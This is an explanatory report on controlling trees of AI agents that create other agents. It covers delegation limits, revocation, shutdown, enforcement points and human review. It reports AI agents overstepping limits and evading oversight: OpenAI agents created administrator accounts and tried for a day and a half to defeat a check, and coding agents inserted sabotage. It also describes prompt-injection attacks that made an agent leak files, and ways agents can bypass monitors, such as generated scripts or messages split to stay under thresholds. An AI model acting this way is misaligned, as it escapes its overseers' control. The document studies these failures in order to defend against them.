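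Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two public collections with about 2,000 attacks that hide instructions in documents or tool results. None succeeded with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They ran each setting only once, and the collections cover attacks on tool use, not deep trees of agents. The result also depends on the policy. If its author wrongly marks a source as trusted, AgentCap will accept whatever that source supplies.

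The delay from checking authorisation can be small. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) timed authorisation checks on artificial data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. In their largest test, with 1,000 users and 500 agents, adding agents and delegation raised the median check from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 privileged actions would wait about 1.4 seconds. The slowest checks were delayed more, and in the largest tests the average time roughly doubled. Delegation chains extended at most two steps beyond the first agent, so the measurements don't show how the delay grows in a deep tree.

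Complexity is probably the bigger drawback. Someone has to list the actions, acceptable purposes and trusted sources, then keep the list up to date. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy for contradictions before it is used, and the program found a permission in the researchers' banking policy that no agent could obtain. A mistake like this blocks legitimate work, and developers under pressure may respond by granting broad permissions again.

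### Should the person or the parent set the limit?

Ibrahim and Li, at the Chinese technology company Huawei, published their framework in June 2026. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, had set out a broader proposal in February. Both reject unlimited inheritance, but they set different upper limits on a sub-agent's authority.

Ibrahim and Li keep a central graph of people, agents and files. A link may record that Alice can view a folder or that she has delegated work to an agent. They describe six forms of delegation: full, limited to certain actions or resources, conditional, limited in depth, limited in time, and valid only after several people approve. A company can add these links to its existing access rules without changing what its employees may do.

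They prove that an agent can perform an action on a file only if some person exists for whom three things are true:

- The person may perform that action on the file.
- A chain of valid delegations leads from the person to the agent.
- The agent has an active session in a scope, such as a department, that covers the file.

In one example, Alice delegates to a Planner agent, which starts DocReader to read a design document and Copilot to change code. The document contains a hidden instruction to publish the code. Even if DocReader tries to follow this instruction, it cannot publish the code, because Planner gave it permission only to view documents.

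The proof doesn't establish that last step. In the basic version of the graph, a delegation link doesn't specify whether it covers reading or writing. Alice may do both, so all three conditions can also hold when DocReader tries to write. To prevent this, Planner has to add a condition that limits the link to reading. The framework allows such conditions, but Ibrahim and Li leave a general theory of attenuation to future work. They prove that an agent never exceeds the rights of the person at the top, but a child can still have more authority than its parent.

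The words "some person" also allow a confused deputy. If Alice and Bob both delegate to Planner, and only Alice may see a file in their shared department, the three conditions hold even while Planner is working for Bob. Running a separate instance of Planner for each user would avoid this.

Tomašev and colleagues take the stricter view that an agent must pass on only the authority that the sub-task needs. They suggest tokens that each holder can restrict further. For example, a token for a Google Drive server could be limited to reading files in the Project X folder. An agent could have standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, but would get access for dangerous ones only when needed, sometimes after human approval. They also propose "meta-permissions", which govern what an agent may grant to others. For example, an agent could need an outside verifier's approval before passing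 on a permission whose risks it cannot judge.

| | Overlaying Governance | Intelligent AI Delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Where authority is kept | In a central graph | Mostly in tokens that agents hold |
| Upper limit for a child | The rights of the person at the top, within a scope | What the sub-task needs from the parent's authority |
| How it ends | Someone removes a link, or a condition lapses | Software cancels tokens along the chain |
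| Suitable setting | One organisation with a server that every agent can reach | Markets of agents from many organisations |
| Evidence | A proof and speed tests on artificial data | Research on human organisations, with no experiments |

For a company's own agents, the central graph is easier to inspect and correct than tokens, and the company can add the parent's limit as a condition. Tokens are better when agents from different organisations work together, because no single server has a record of all of them.

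Tomašev and colleagues also apply the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, to agents that direct other agents and to people who oversee agents. They don't propose a number, because it depends on the task, the reliability of the agents and how serious mistakes would be. For human oversight, they focus on how many agents an expert can watch without too much fatigue or too many errors.

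The number of agents that one agent directs can differ greatly from the number that a person is responsible for. If every agent directs at most ten others, no agent in a tree of 1,111 has too many direct subordinates, but the person who started the tree is responsible for all 1,111. A limit on the number of children therefore protects parent agents from overload, but not the person. A company could instead measure how many agents a reviewer can handle and multiply this by the number of reviewers on duty. If three reviewers can handle 20 agents each, the limit for agents that need human supervision is 60.

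### Withdrawing authority during a task

Suppose the security team notices at 14:10 that the child is opening invoices from the wrong year. With AgentCap, the team can revoke the child's token. The grandchild's token then fails too, even if the team doesn't know the grandchild exists, because the gateway checks the whole chain each time.

In Ibrahim and Li's graph, the team would delete the link from the parent to the child. The child and grandchild lose access at their next check, unless another valid chain leads to them. Some systems keep such access on purpose. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes one, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access while at least one independent chain remains valid. This makes sense if two teams share a translation agent and one stops using it. But if an attacker has taken over that agent, the security team has to block the agent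 itself, because deleting one team's link would leave the other team exposed.

A full revocation may be too drastic while the team is still unsure what happened. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the authority an agent has received from the part it can currently use. So the team could suspend the grandchild's read access while examining the child, then restore it without issuing new tokens.

Software can also withdraw authority automatically. AgentCap gives every agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each anomaly, such as a refused request. After two anomalies in a row, the score is 0.392 and the agent can no longer write. After three, it is 0.274, and the software revokes everything and isolates the agent. Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose that a sudden drop in an agent's reputation should cancel tokens throughout its chain.

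Automatic withdrawal is fast but can punish honest agents. In AgentCap's banking example, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to send money, and one anomaly is enough to lose that right. Each normal result closes only 1% of the remaining gap to a perfect score, so the agent needs 79 of them to get back to 0.8. A sub-agent that runs for a minute may never regain the right. Attackers could also trigger withdrawals deliberately. Tomašev and colleagues list false complaints that damage an agent's reputation among the threats to their system. With automatic cancellation, such complaints could disable every agent below the victim.

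Revoking an agent's authority does not undo what the agent has already done with it. An invoice that the grandchild has read stays in its context and perhaps in its parent's, and a payment that has left the bank must be reversed separately.

### Stopping the whole tree

An agent without permissions can keep running, using computing resources and perhaps sending messages to other agents. It can resume work if it finds another credential. If its parent has stopped, it is an orphan, and perhaps nobody is waiting for its result.

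Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that is shutting down tells its sub-agents to shut down too, and they pass the signal on. This depends on every agent along the way. Suppose each hand-over of the signal fails 1% of the time, independently of the others. In a tree with ten children per agent and three levels below the root, the expected number of agents that don't get the signal is

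10 × (1 − 0.99) + 100 × (1 − 0.99²) + 1,000 × (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 32

If the signal to one of the root's children is lost, that child and its 110 descendants keep running. It is safer for the harness to keep its own list of running agents and stop each one directly. Even then, the list may omit an agent that another agent started through the shell, and the harness may crash.

Expiry times still work in these cases because they don't require anyone to send a message. The service checks the token's expiry time against its own clock and refuses the request if that time has passed. Under attenuation, no child's token can last longer than its parent's. If the root's token expires at 17:00, every token derived from it will have expired by then, including those held by agents that nobody knows about.

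A company can make tokens expire much sooner by requiring renewal. Suppose every token lasts five minutes, and only a running parent can renew its child's token. If the parent crashes, the child and all its descendants lose their authority within five minutes. A child that makes 60 requests a minute could make at most 300 more after the crash.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the possible damage but require more frequent renewals. With 1,111 agents, renewing every five minutes means about four renewals a second, and renewing every 30 seconds means 37. A brief failure of the renewal service could also stop every agent. South mentions that long tasks may outlast their tokens and need a safe way to continue. If developers solve this by letting agents renew their own tokens indefinitely, expiry no longer stops orphaned agents.

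Expiry also fails if an agent can turn temporary authority into permanent authority. OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. An agent with a five-minute token can do lasting harm by creating an account that has no expiry time. The right to create accounts and credentials therefore needs tighter limits than most permissions, and any credential an agent creates should expire no later than the agent's own credential.

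Services that check tokens will reject an agent whose token has expired, but the agent's program can keep running, so it needs a separate time limit. Reid and colleagues suggest that each agent shut down automatically after a fixed period. Software outside the agent should run this timer so that it still works if the agent gets stuck in a loop.

They also recommend platform-wide limits on the number of agents running at once, their request rate and the resources they use. These limits keep orphans from consuming everything, provided the platform counts running agents correctly. If it frees the children's places when their parent stops, even though the children are still running, a crash could make room for a second tree of agents beside the first. The platform should free a place only after confirming that the agent in it has stopped.

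Limits on the depth of agent creation and on the number of agents running at once do not cap the total number started, so a system also needs a limit on that total and a shared budget for money and computing.

### Does a declaration make delegation end?

In *LCM*, Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) propose a way to do without a depth limit. They were concerned that an agent might pass its whole task to a child, which would pass it to another child, and so on without any agent doing the work. LCM stands for Lossless Context Management, a method for storing an agent's history that they built into a coding agent called Volt.

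In Volt, a sub-agent that tries to start another must fill in two fields: `delegated_scope`, the work it is handing over, and `kept_work`, the work it will still do itself. If it cannot specify what it is keeping, the software rejects the request and instructs it to do the work directly. Ehrlich and Blackman argue that each delegation must therefore reduce the agent's responsibility, and that this guarantees the chain ends.

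The guarantee doesn't follow. A proof of this kind needs a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever, such as AgentCap's whole number d. Volt's fields contain ordinary language, and Ehrlich and Blackman don't define a measure of the work described in them. An agent could write "I will check the result" and hand over everything else. If its child and every agent after it did the same, each would keep some work but none would start the task.

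Even if each task handed over is really smaller than the last, delegation may never end. If each agent keeps half of its task and hands over the other half, the remaining work shrinks to 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on without reaching zero. The chain ends only if there is a smallest piece of work that agents cannot divide. Tasks can also grow, for example when an agent fixing one error discovers three more.

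The guard also has exceptions. It doesn't apply to the first agent, which can cause only one unguarded step, or to read-only agents that cannot create others. The exception for parallel work is more serious. An agent that starts two or more children at once doesn't have to declare what it keeps, so it could pass nearly its whole task to one child and something trivial to another. Volt also has a tool that starts one sub-agent for each item in a list, and those sub-agents can use the same tool. Ehrlich and Blackman say this has not caused endless recursion, probably because each level works on smaller units, but their experience with the tool doesn't show that endless recursion is impossible.

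Tests of Volt also showed no runaway delegation. But the tests consisted of questions about long collections of text, and Volt mostly answered them by applying one prompt to many items in parallel, without starting an agent for each item. Such tasks give an agent little reason to build a long chain of delegation, so they hardly test the guard.

The declaration is still useful. It can stop an agent from passing on its exact task without thinking, and it records who was supposed to do what. A reviewer could later compare that record with what each agent did.

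A numerical limit can provide the guarantee that the declaration lacks. Suppose the root agent receives 100 tickets, each new child uses up one, and a parent can share its remaining tickets with its children. If the harness keeps the count and no agent can make new tickets, at most 100 sub-agents will ever start, whether they form a long chain or a wide tree.

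## How can software enforce a rule on every agent?

A limit of 100 tickets holds because the harness keeps the count and no agent can change it. Software can enforce many other rules in the same way. It needs an enforcement point, a program outside the agents that every action must pass through. This program can allow, block or hold each action. Software also needs policy as code, rules written so exactly that a program can check whether an action complies. "No customer data leaves the company without approval" becomes policy as code once the program can identify customer data, detect when it would leave the company and check whether that has been approved.

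### The case for automating the check

The argument for automated enforcement has four premises:

1. Agents act faster than people can review their actions.
2. A rule attached to an action or a resource covers a new agent from its first step.
3. Agents cannot rewrite a check that runs outside them, provided it is properly separated from them.
4. Someone can write the rule so that a program can apply it.

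If all four hold for a rule, software should check it before each action.

Software can check actions much faster than one reviewer, who couldn't have kept up with the 80 agents in Anthropic's game experiment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcement point called FORGE that made about 24,000 decisions a second in a replay of recorded requests. If 1,111 agents each took one significant action every ten seconds, they would use less than 1% of that capacity.

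Rules most need to cover new agents when agents can create other agents. A rule on exports from the customer database applies to any agent that requests an export, even one that another agent started through the shell a second ago and that nobody knows about.

The agents' credentials must give no access to the enforcement point's code, rules or records. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to the package store they shared. If an enforcement point had run there under the same accounts, the agents could have switched it off.

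The argument for automatic enforcement applies only where software can tell whether a rule has been broken, and for many rules it can't. A program can check whether an email goes to an outside address, but not whether a loan offer treats poorer customers fairly.

### Prompts, built-in checks and enforcement points

Developers can also put a rule in the agent's prompt or build a check into the agent's own code. The three methods differ most when something goes wrong:

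| | Instruction in a prompt | Check inside the agent | Enforcement point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone misleads the model | The action goes ahead | The check may still stop it | The action fails |
| The agent can write code | Makes no difference | The agent may edit or avoid the check | The rule holds if there is no other route |
| The agent starts a sub-agent | The rule applies if the parent passes it on | The rule applies if the child's code includes the check | The rule applies from the first action |
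| The rule needs judgement | The model can try to follow it | A second model can try to judge | Software has to hold the action for a person or a model |

*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) calls rules in prompts "Pretty Please" requests. It recommends using them to guide an agent, but using something stricter than a prompt to enforce any rule that can be defined exactly.

Palumbo and colleagues compared a prompt with FORGE's checks, using an agent that ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. The agent had to summarise a document and email the summary, but the document contained hidden instructions to send top-secret files to an outsider as part of a supposedly compulsory audit. Although a prompt told the agent not to leak anything, it followed the hidden instructions in all five trials. When FORGE checked the agent's actions, no files leaked. Five trials with an older model don't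 show how often current models would fall for this trick, but if one does, a prompt alone can't block the leak.

Many products still depend on prompts to enforce rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in products and found that five rely on the model to obey. These include the instruction files that people write for Claude Code and Cursor. None of the academic proposals it examined rely on the model in this way. The people with the least technical knowledge get the weakest enforcement, because users write their rules in ordinary language, which usually ends up in the prompt, while developers can write rules that a program enforces.

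### What a monitor can enforce

Enforcement points originated in operating systems, where a reference monitor checks each attempt to use a file or device. The usual source for the idea is James P. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify that it works.

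Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program before a forbidden one. Such a rule must meet three conditions:

- It judges each run by itself, without regard to what the program might have done in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

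Rules of this kind are called safety properties, and they say that something bad never happens. Limits on who may open a file qualify. "Every customer who pays eventually gets the goods" does not, because at any moment the delivery could still come. A monitor that can only stop agents therefore cannot make them do something useful. It could have blocked the attack on Hugging Face, but it could not have made one of the agents alert a human. (A monitor that may add actions of its own can do more, such as sending the alert itself.)

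A rule against leaking information fails the first condition. An email reveals a secret if a different secret would have led to a different email, but a monitor observes only one run. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule, so they also block some harmless runs.

His example of such a rule forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The monitor starts in a state called "no file read" and switches to "file read" when the program first reads a file. In the second state, it blocks every message the program tries to send.

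A rule against sending anything after reading a file is harder to apply when agents can create agents. If each agent has its own monitor, a parent can read the file and pass the contents to a new child, which can send them because its monitor has no record of the read. If all agents share one monitor, a single read would stop every agent from sending anything. The enforcement software therefore has to track what each agent passes to which other agents.

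### Rules about a sequence of steps

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy set out a general form for such rules in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (March 2026). They argue that the violations companies worry about, like the leaked customer summary described earlier, usually arise from the order and combination of steps, so checking each action on its own cannot detect them.

An agent's path is the list of steps it has taken so far, each with its type, input and output. A step can be a call to the language model, the use of a tool, or delegation to another agent, which then has a path of its own. A policy is a function

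π(A, P, s, Σ)

that the enforcement point calculates before each step. A is the agent's identity, including its owner, purpose and risk class. P is the path so far, s is the proposed step, and Σ is a record shared across the whole organisation. The result is a number between 0 and 1, the probability that taking step s would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

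Ordinary access control is a simple case that uses only A and the type of s and always returns 0 or 1. Prompts don't fit the form because they change what an agent is likely to propose but don't evaluate the proposal.

The software keeps a few values for each task and updates them after every step, so it doesn't have to reread a path that can be thousands of steps long. These values are the highest sensitivity of any data read so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps taken. The shared record holds information that no single path contains, such as which agents have seen which kinds of data and who delegated to whom. A bank needs this record to keep its advisers' agents from passing news of a pending deal to its traders' agents.

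Some rules depend only on the agent's identity and setup, so the software can check them once, before a task starts. For example, it can refuse an agent that has no named owner, or one whose instructions or tools have changed since registration.

Suppose a company rates the sensitivity of its data from 0 to 10. One rule scores a proposed step that sends something outside the company by taking the highest sensitivity of the data the agent has read so far and dividing it by 10. Any other step scores 0. If an agent has read data rated 4 and proposes to email a client, that step scores 0.4. Depending on the thresholds the company has set, the software then lets the step through, pauses the agent to give it a hint or ask a person, or ends the task.

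Kaptein and colleagues present this as a conceptual framework and report no experiments. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, the company that makes the implementation they describe.

### A label that follows the data

Suppose a company has a rule that no agent may email outsiders after reading customer records. Agent A has permission to read records and to send email. A starts agent B with permission only to send email, which satisfies attenuation because B has less authority than A.

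| Step | Check on that agent alone | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| A reads the customer records | Allowed | Customer data |
| A summarises them | Allowed | Customer data |
| A starts B and puts the summary in its instructions | Allowed | Customer data |
| B drafts an email | Allowed | Customer data |
| B sends the email to an outsider | Allowed, because B has read no records | Customer data, so the enforcement point blocks it |

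FORGE tracks labels by recording each event and the earlier events that may have influenced it. Palumbo and colleagues write its rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases. In ordinary words, the rules for this example are:

- An event carries the label if it reads customer records.
- An event carries the label if it depends on an event that carries it.
- Block an action if it carries the label and sends something outside.

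The second rule can apply any number of times. If B had started C, and C had started D to send the email, the label would have reached D too.

B might try to send its email before the record shows that A has read anything, so FORGE delays its decision until it has recorded every event that the email may depend on. Kyvvu's shared record updates with a slight delay, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

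Labels also have to pass from child to parent, since a child reports back to its parent. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a parent that reads its child's result takes on the result's label. The parent can instead pass on the sealed result without reading it, which keeps the parent free to do other work. In *SafeFlow* (2026), a label stays until an explicit release rule allows the data out, and a model cannot remove it by writing an explanation. The company in the example might release a summary after a program has reduced it to totals for groups of at least 100 customers.

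The main drawback is that labels spread too far. A language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so to be safe, everything A writes after reading the records has to carry the label. If A then starts an agent to email a hotel and ask for its prices, the enforcement point blocks that email too. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) calls this way of labelling sound but possibly too conservative, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent's label can quickly become too restrictive.

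Labeling only text that repeats something from the records would be too lenient. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where the content reappears, from implicit influence, where it only affects a decision. Suppose A learns from the records that a customer is bankrupt and has B tell a supplier to cancel that customer's order. The message contains nothing from the records, but the supplier can guess the reason.

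Developers can reduce the problem by dividing the work carefully. If A starts the hotel agent before reading any records, the hotel agent has no label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* mentions another method, which is to work out which messages influenced a response and then regenerate it from those messages alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documents from a known source could get less restrictive labels than text from an unknown website.

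### One counter for the whole tree

Labels control where data goes, but they don't limit total spending. Limiting it requires the shared spending counter described earlier, which must also handle simultaneous requests. Suppose A and all its descendants have 300 dollars left between them, and B and C each request a payment of 200 dollars. If the software reads the balance for both requests before it records either payment, it approves both and the tree overspends by 100 dollars. To prevent this, the counter has to check the balance and reserve the money in one indivisible operation. If B's request is processed first, it reduces the balance to 100 dollars, and C's request fails.

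This counter and the shared record of labels are both central components. If either fails, the company has to stop all its agents or let them act unchecked. Where regulation demands guarantees, Kaptein and colleagues accept only stopping the agents, and they recommend backup systems.

Minsky and Ungureanu (2000), in *Law-Governed Interaction*, offer a way to avoid part of this dependence when enforcing rules on open groups of software agents, whose members come and go and may have different makers. Each agent gets a controller, a trusted program that sits between the agent and the network. All controllers apply the same set of rules, called the law, but each keeps its own agent's records, which the agent cannot change.

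Their main example is a database that many agents use. Each query uses one unit of an agent's budget, and an agent can give part of its budget to another. If a regulator gives agent A 1,000 units and A passes 300 to agent B, A's controller subtracts 300 and B's adds 300. All the agents that later share these units can make at most 1,000 queries in total, and no central program has to count the queries. Agents join the group voluntarily, but they must join to use the database if it accepts only messages sent through a controller.

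The method would suit a tree of agents well. Each parent could give its children some of its money, and labels could travel with the messages between controllers. But a child can be left holding money it no longer needs, and some rules, such as stopping all emails after ten complaints, still require a shared record. Minsky and Ungureanu designed this version for accidental violations and addressed deliberate ones in other work. Agents that look for weaknesses would have many controllers to attack instead of one.

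### Sharing a budget for risk

When several rules apply to one step, Kaptein and colleagues combine their scores into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

If two rules give 0.1 and 0.2, then v = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, which is meant to be the chance that the step breaks at least one of them.

With many rules, low scores can add up to needless blocks. If twenty rules each give a step 0.05, then v = 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, and a company that blocks everything above 0.5 would stop the step. The formula is correct only if the rules are independent. If all twenty react to the same fact, such as an unfamiliar recipient, the true risk may be close to 5%. Kaptein and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem and advise companies to run a new rule in record-only mode before letting it block anything. Grouping related rules and counting only the highest score in each group would also help.

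They then extend the score to the fleet, meaning all the agents in an organisation. The organisation sets a risk budget, B, and tries to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping the expected sum of the tasks' final scores at or below B. If B is 0.1, a hundred running tasks can have an average expected score of at most 0.001. If the agents start more agents and the number of tasks rises to 1,111, the average has to fall to about 0.00009. Unlike a fixed per-agent limit, the budget therefore allows less risk per task as the population grows.

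The risk budget has several weaknesses. One is that it applies to each moment, so even a low budget can allow many violations over time. If B is 0.1 and each task lasts six minutes, the company accepts about one violation an hour, or 24 a day.

Counting only a task's final score is also questionable. In the email example, an agent could send a message that scores 0.4, be allowed to continue, and finish by saving a file, which scores 0. The task would then add nothing to the total, even though it may have leaked data. Combining the scores of all the steps the software allowed would be safer.

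The framework doesn't specify which tasks to stop when the budget runs out. One fast-growing tree of agents could use up the budget and stop everybody else's work. Kaptein and colleagues also leave open whether a sub-agent's score should count towards its parent's.

Most importantly, nobody has shown that the scores are probabilities. Kyvvu treats them as ratings of severity, and Kaptein and colleagues call calibration the central open problem. Calibrating the scores requires many recorded runs in which people have marked the true violations. Until that is done, a total of 0.1 doesn't mean that we should expect 0.1 violations on average. A spending counter or a yes-or-no rule about labels doesn't have this problem.

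### Routes around the enforcement point

FORGE's guarantee depends on two conditions. Every relevant action has to pass through the monitor, and the record of events has to be accurate.

Generated code can defeat both. Suppose an agent writes a script that reads the customer records and posts them on a website. If the enforcement point sees only the request to run the script, nothing in that request would trigger a block. FORGE catches some of these scripts because it also intercepts two common Python libraries for web requests. But it misses a script that opens a network connection directly, and Palumbo and colleagues do not guarantee enforcement over such routes.

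*ActPlane* (2026) turns rules into checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which starts programs and opens files. One of its example rules stops an agent from committing code unless the tests have passed. Because the kernel also starts any program that an agent launches through the shell, a check there can cover agents the harness never registered. However, the kernel handles files and connections, so a rule about, say, customer summaries is harder to write there.

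A company can also make it harder for agents to bypass the enforcement point. It can run them on machines whose only network connection leads through that point, and it can store login credentials there. FORGE, for example, can add credentials to a web request after approving it, so an agent that bypasses FORGE has none to use. These measures don't protect against credentials that agents find elsewhere, as OpenAI's agents did, or against shared services that can carry messages, such as OpenAI's package store.

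Kaptein and colleagues assumed that current agents don't plan ways around the enforcement point, but they called this assumption fragile. Four months later, OpenAI's agents spent much of a day and a half trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. Designers should now expect agents to search for gaps. This is another reason to prefer labels to risk scores where possible. An agent could split a customer list into fifty messages that each score just below the threshold, but each would still carry the label.

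### Rules that miss their purpose

Even a perfect enforcement point can only apply the rule as written. Suppose the company's rule is "No customer data may leave without a manager's approval", and the translated version checks whether the agent's path contains an approval. Once a manager approves one email to the company's accountant, the path contains an approval, so the agent can send customer data to anybody. A correct version would tie each approval to one message and one recipient.

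Mistakes like this are likely when a language model does the translation. Palumbo and colleagues warn that a model can leave out a condition or add one that nobody asked for. They check that every requirement has at least one formal rule and that every formal rule is based on the original text. These checks would catch a missing rule more easily than the mistake about approvals.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a program to make sure the translated rules don't refer to invented tools or users, and a second model to judge whether they fit what the user wanted. The second model can misunderstand that too. In the paper's field tests, formal rules hindered agents doing legitimate work.

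The facts given to a rule can also be wrong. *VeriGuard* (2025) verifies its policy code before use, but in its experiments a language model extracts the inputs for that code from the agent's data. If the model classifies an outside address as internal, the verified code will apply the rule as if the address were internal.

Companies can test a translated rule on actions it should allow and actions it should block, including near misses such as a second email when only one was approved. They should also record which version of the rule was in force at each step, so that if they discover a mistake, they can find the decisions it affected.

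### Measured benefits and costs

Palumbo and colleagues provide the fullest set of measurements for such a system. In the test closest to the problem of agents that create agents, five types of agent worked together to find out whether certain drugs affect certain health outcomes. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval before reading drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration, and a new instance could not reuse an earlier instance's approval.

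The agents made 40 unauthorised requests in 15 trials without FORGE, whereas no unauthorised request succeeded with it. FORGE blocked new instances until they had asked for approval, and they then continued. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. With FORGE, the average time rose from 59 to 67 seconds and the average cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents, mainly because agents retried after a refusal. The rule was easy to satisfy, and the developers had fixed the types of agent in advance, so the test doesn't show how well FORGE would handle a deep tree.

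Enforcement can also help agents complete their tasks. In a test of customer service for an airline, three models had to follow detailed rules about bookings, refunds and baggage. They completed 74.7% of the tasks without FORGE and 81.5% with it. In a test for a shop, the completion rate rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%. A wrong booking can make a task impossible to complete, but if FORGE blocks it and gives the reason, the agent can correct itself. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that checks before an action can raise task success by preventing silent errors of this kind.

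With FORGE, GPT-5.2 improved from 63% to 77.5% on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model without FORGE, fell from 82.5% to 81%. The average airline task took 5% longer and cost 4% more. The formal rules came from the benchmark's own written policies, so they probably fitted the tasks better than a company's first set of rules would.

The drawbacks were much greater in a test of hidden instructions. Palumbo and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4o on 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks, five times for each defence. In every row below, the software also repeated the user's request after each tool result, which is itself a simple defence.

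| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| A model picks the tools that the task needs | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| FORGE checks what the user asked for and where each detail came from | 0.2% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| FORGE applies labels to the agent's whole context | 0.3% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

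The figures for successful attacks leave out attempts that FORGE completely blocked. The benchmark's usual scoring counts some of these as successes and gives 0.9% and 0.6% for the last two rows. The attacks that still worked affected the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

Labelling the whole context stopped almost every attack, but it also stopped about 60% of the ordinary work the agent could otherwise do. Once the agent had read any untrusted text, FORGE refused all of the agent's consequential actions. The more detailed rules allowed such an action if the user had asked for it and the recipient came from an acceptable source. These rules were just as secure and nearly twice as useful, but someone has to write and maintain them.

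The value of the extra security depends on how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose a company runs 10,000 tasks and attackers target 100 of them. Compared with letting a model pick the tools, FORGE's detailed rules would prevent about three more attacks but leave about 1,085 more tasks unfinished. The rules would be worthwhile only if one successful attack did nearly 400 times as much harm as one unfinished task. A leak of customer records could easily do that much harm, but a false entry in someone's calendar probably wouldn't.

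## Who decides the cases that software cannot decide?

FORGE can check whether the user named an email's recipient, because the answer is in its record of events, but that record doesn't show whether the email will mislead its reader. Most companies would want every agent to follow rules such as "Do not mislead a customer" and "stay within the purpose of the task", but neither translates well into policy as code.

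Suppose an agent tells a customer that a phone plan has no cancellation fee. This is true, but customers who cancel must still pay for three more months. A check for false statements would pass the message, and requiring every message to list every charge would produce messages that nobody reads. Whether the message misleads depends on what this customer asked and what they will probably conclude.

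Purpose is just as hard to check. If an agent that compares invoices with contracts looks up who owns a supplier, it may be following up a sign of fraud or straying from its task, and the tool call is identical in both cases.

Reviewers may also disagree about which actions are safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had three language models play reviewers and sort 125 actions of coding agents into safe, needing approval, and forbidden. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one called 87, so a different attitude to risk was enough to nearly double the number. Because the reviewers were models, the study doesn't measure disagreement between humans.

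When a rule covers cases that software cannot decide, a company can have a person decide each case, have another AI system decide, or forbid the whole kind of action.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose 1,000 agents each take 20 consequential actions an hour, such as sending an offer or changing a customer's record. If a person needs two minutes to judge each of these 20,000 actions, the company needs about 667 reviewers working at once, or two for every three agents.

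Suppose 0.1% of the actions break the rule, and an automated filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless actions. People review only what the filter flags.

| | Per hour |
|---|---|
| Actions | 20,000 |
| Violations | 20 |
| Violations that the filter flags | 19 |
| Harmless actions that the filter flags | about 200 |
| Flags for people to review | about 219 |
| Violations that the filter misses | 1 |

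The 219 flags raised each hour take 7.3 hours to review, so the company needs eight reviewers instead of 667. Seven would fall behind by nine cases an hour. One reviewer can now cover about 137 agents. However, only 9% of the flags are real violations, and one violation an hour gets through unseen.

The reviewers' workload depends almost entirely on the filter's false alarm rate. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless actions instead of 1%, four reviewers would be enough. If it wrongly flagged 26%, as one setting of Turan's filter did, the company would need 174. Turan chose difficult actions, so a filter should do better on ordinary work. But rules that are hard to write as code produce many difficult cases.

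The example also assumes that violations arrive at a steady rate. Suppose a misleading web page causes 200 of the agents to break the rule with every action for an hour. The filter then produces nearly 4,000 flags, enough to occupy 132 reviewers. Software that groups flags by their probable cause would help more than extra staff, because one person could pause all 200 agents with a single decision.

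### Why reviewers stop noticing

A person who reviewed unfiltered actions at this pace would see one violation about every 33 hours. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects evidence on what happens to people who try, including approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated requests stop reading what they approve, and automation bias, in which people accept a system's suggestions even when these are wrong. People also lose the skills they need to spot mistakes when they no longer do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because a better machine leaves its operator less prepared to step in when it fails.

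Mitchell and colleagues add that companies often train models on human feedback. If that feedback includes careless approvals, later models may learn to do what tired reviewers let through.

Developers can miss sabotage by coding agents, and warnings don't fully solve the problem. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi et al., 2026) cites a study of over 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage the agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned the developers, 56% accepted the malicious code.

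Turan turns fatigue into a formula. A reviewer who has already handled n cases catches a violation with probability

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))
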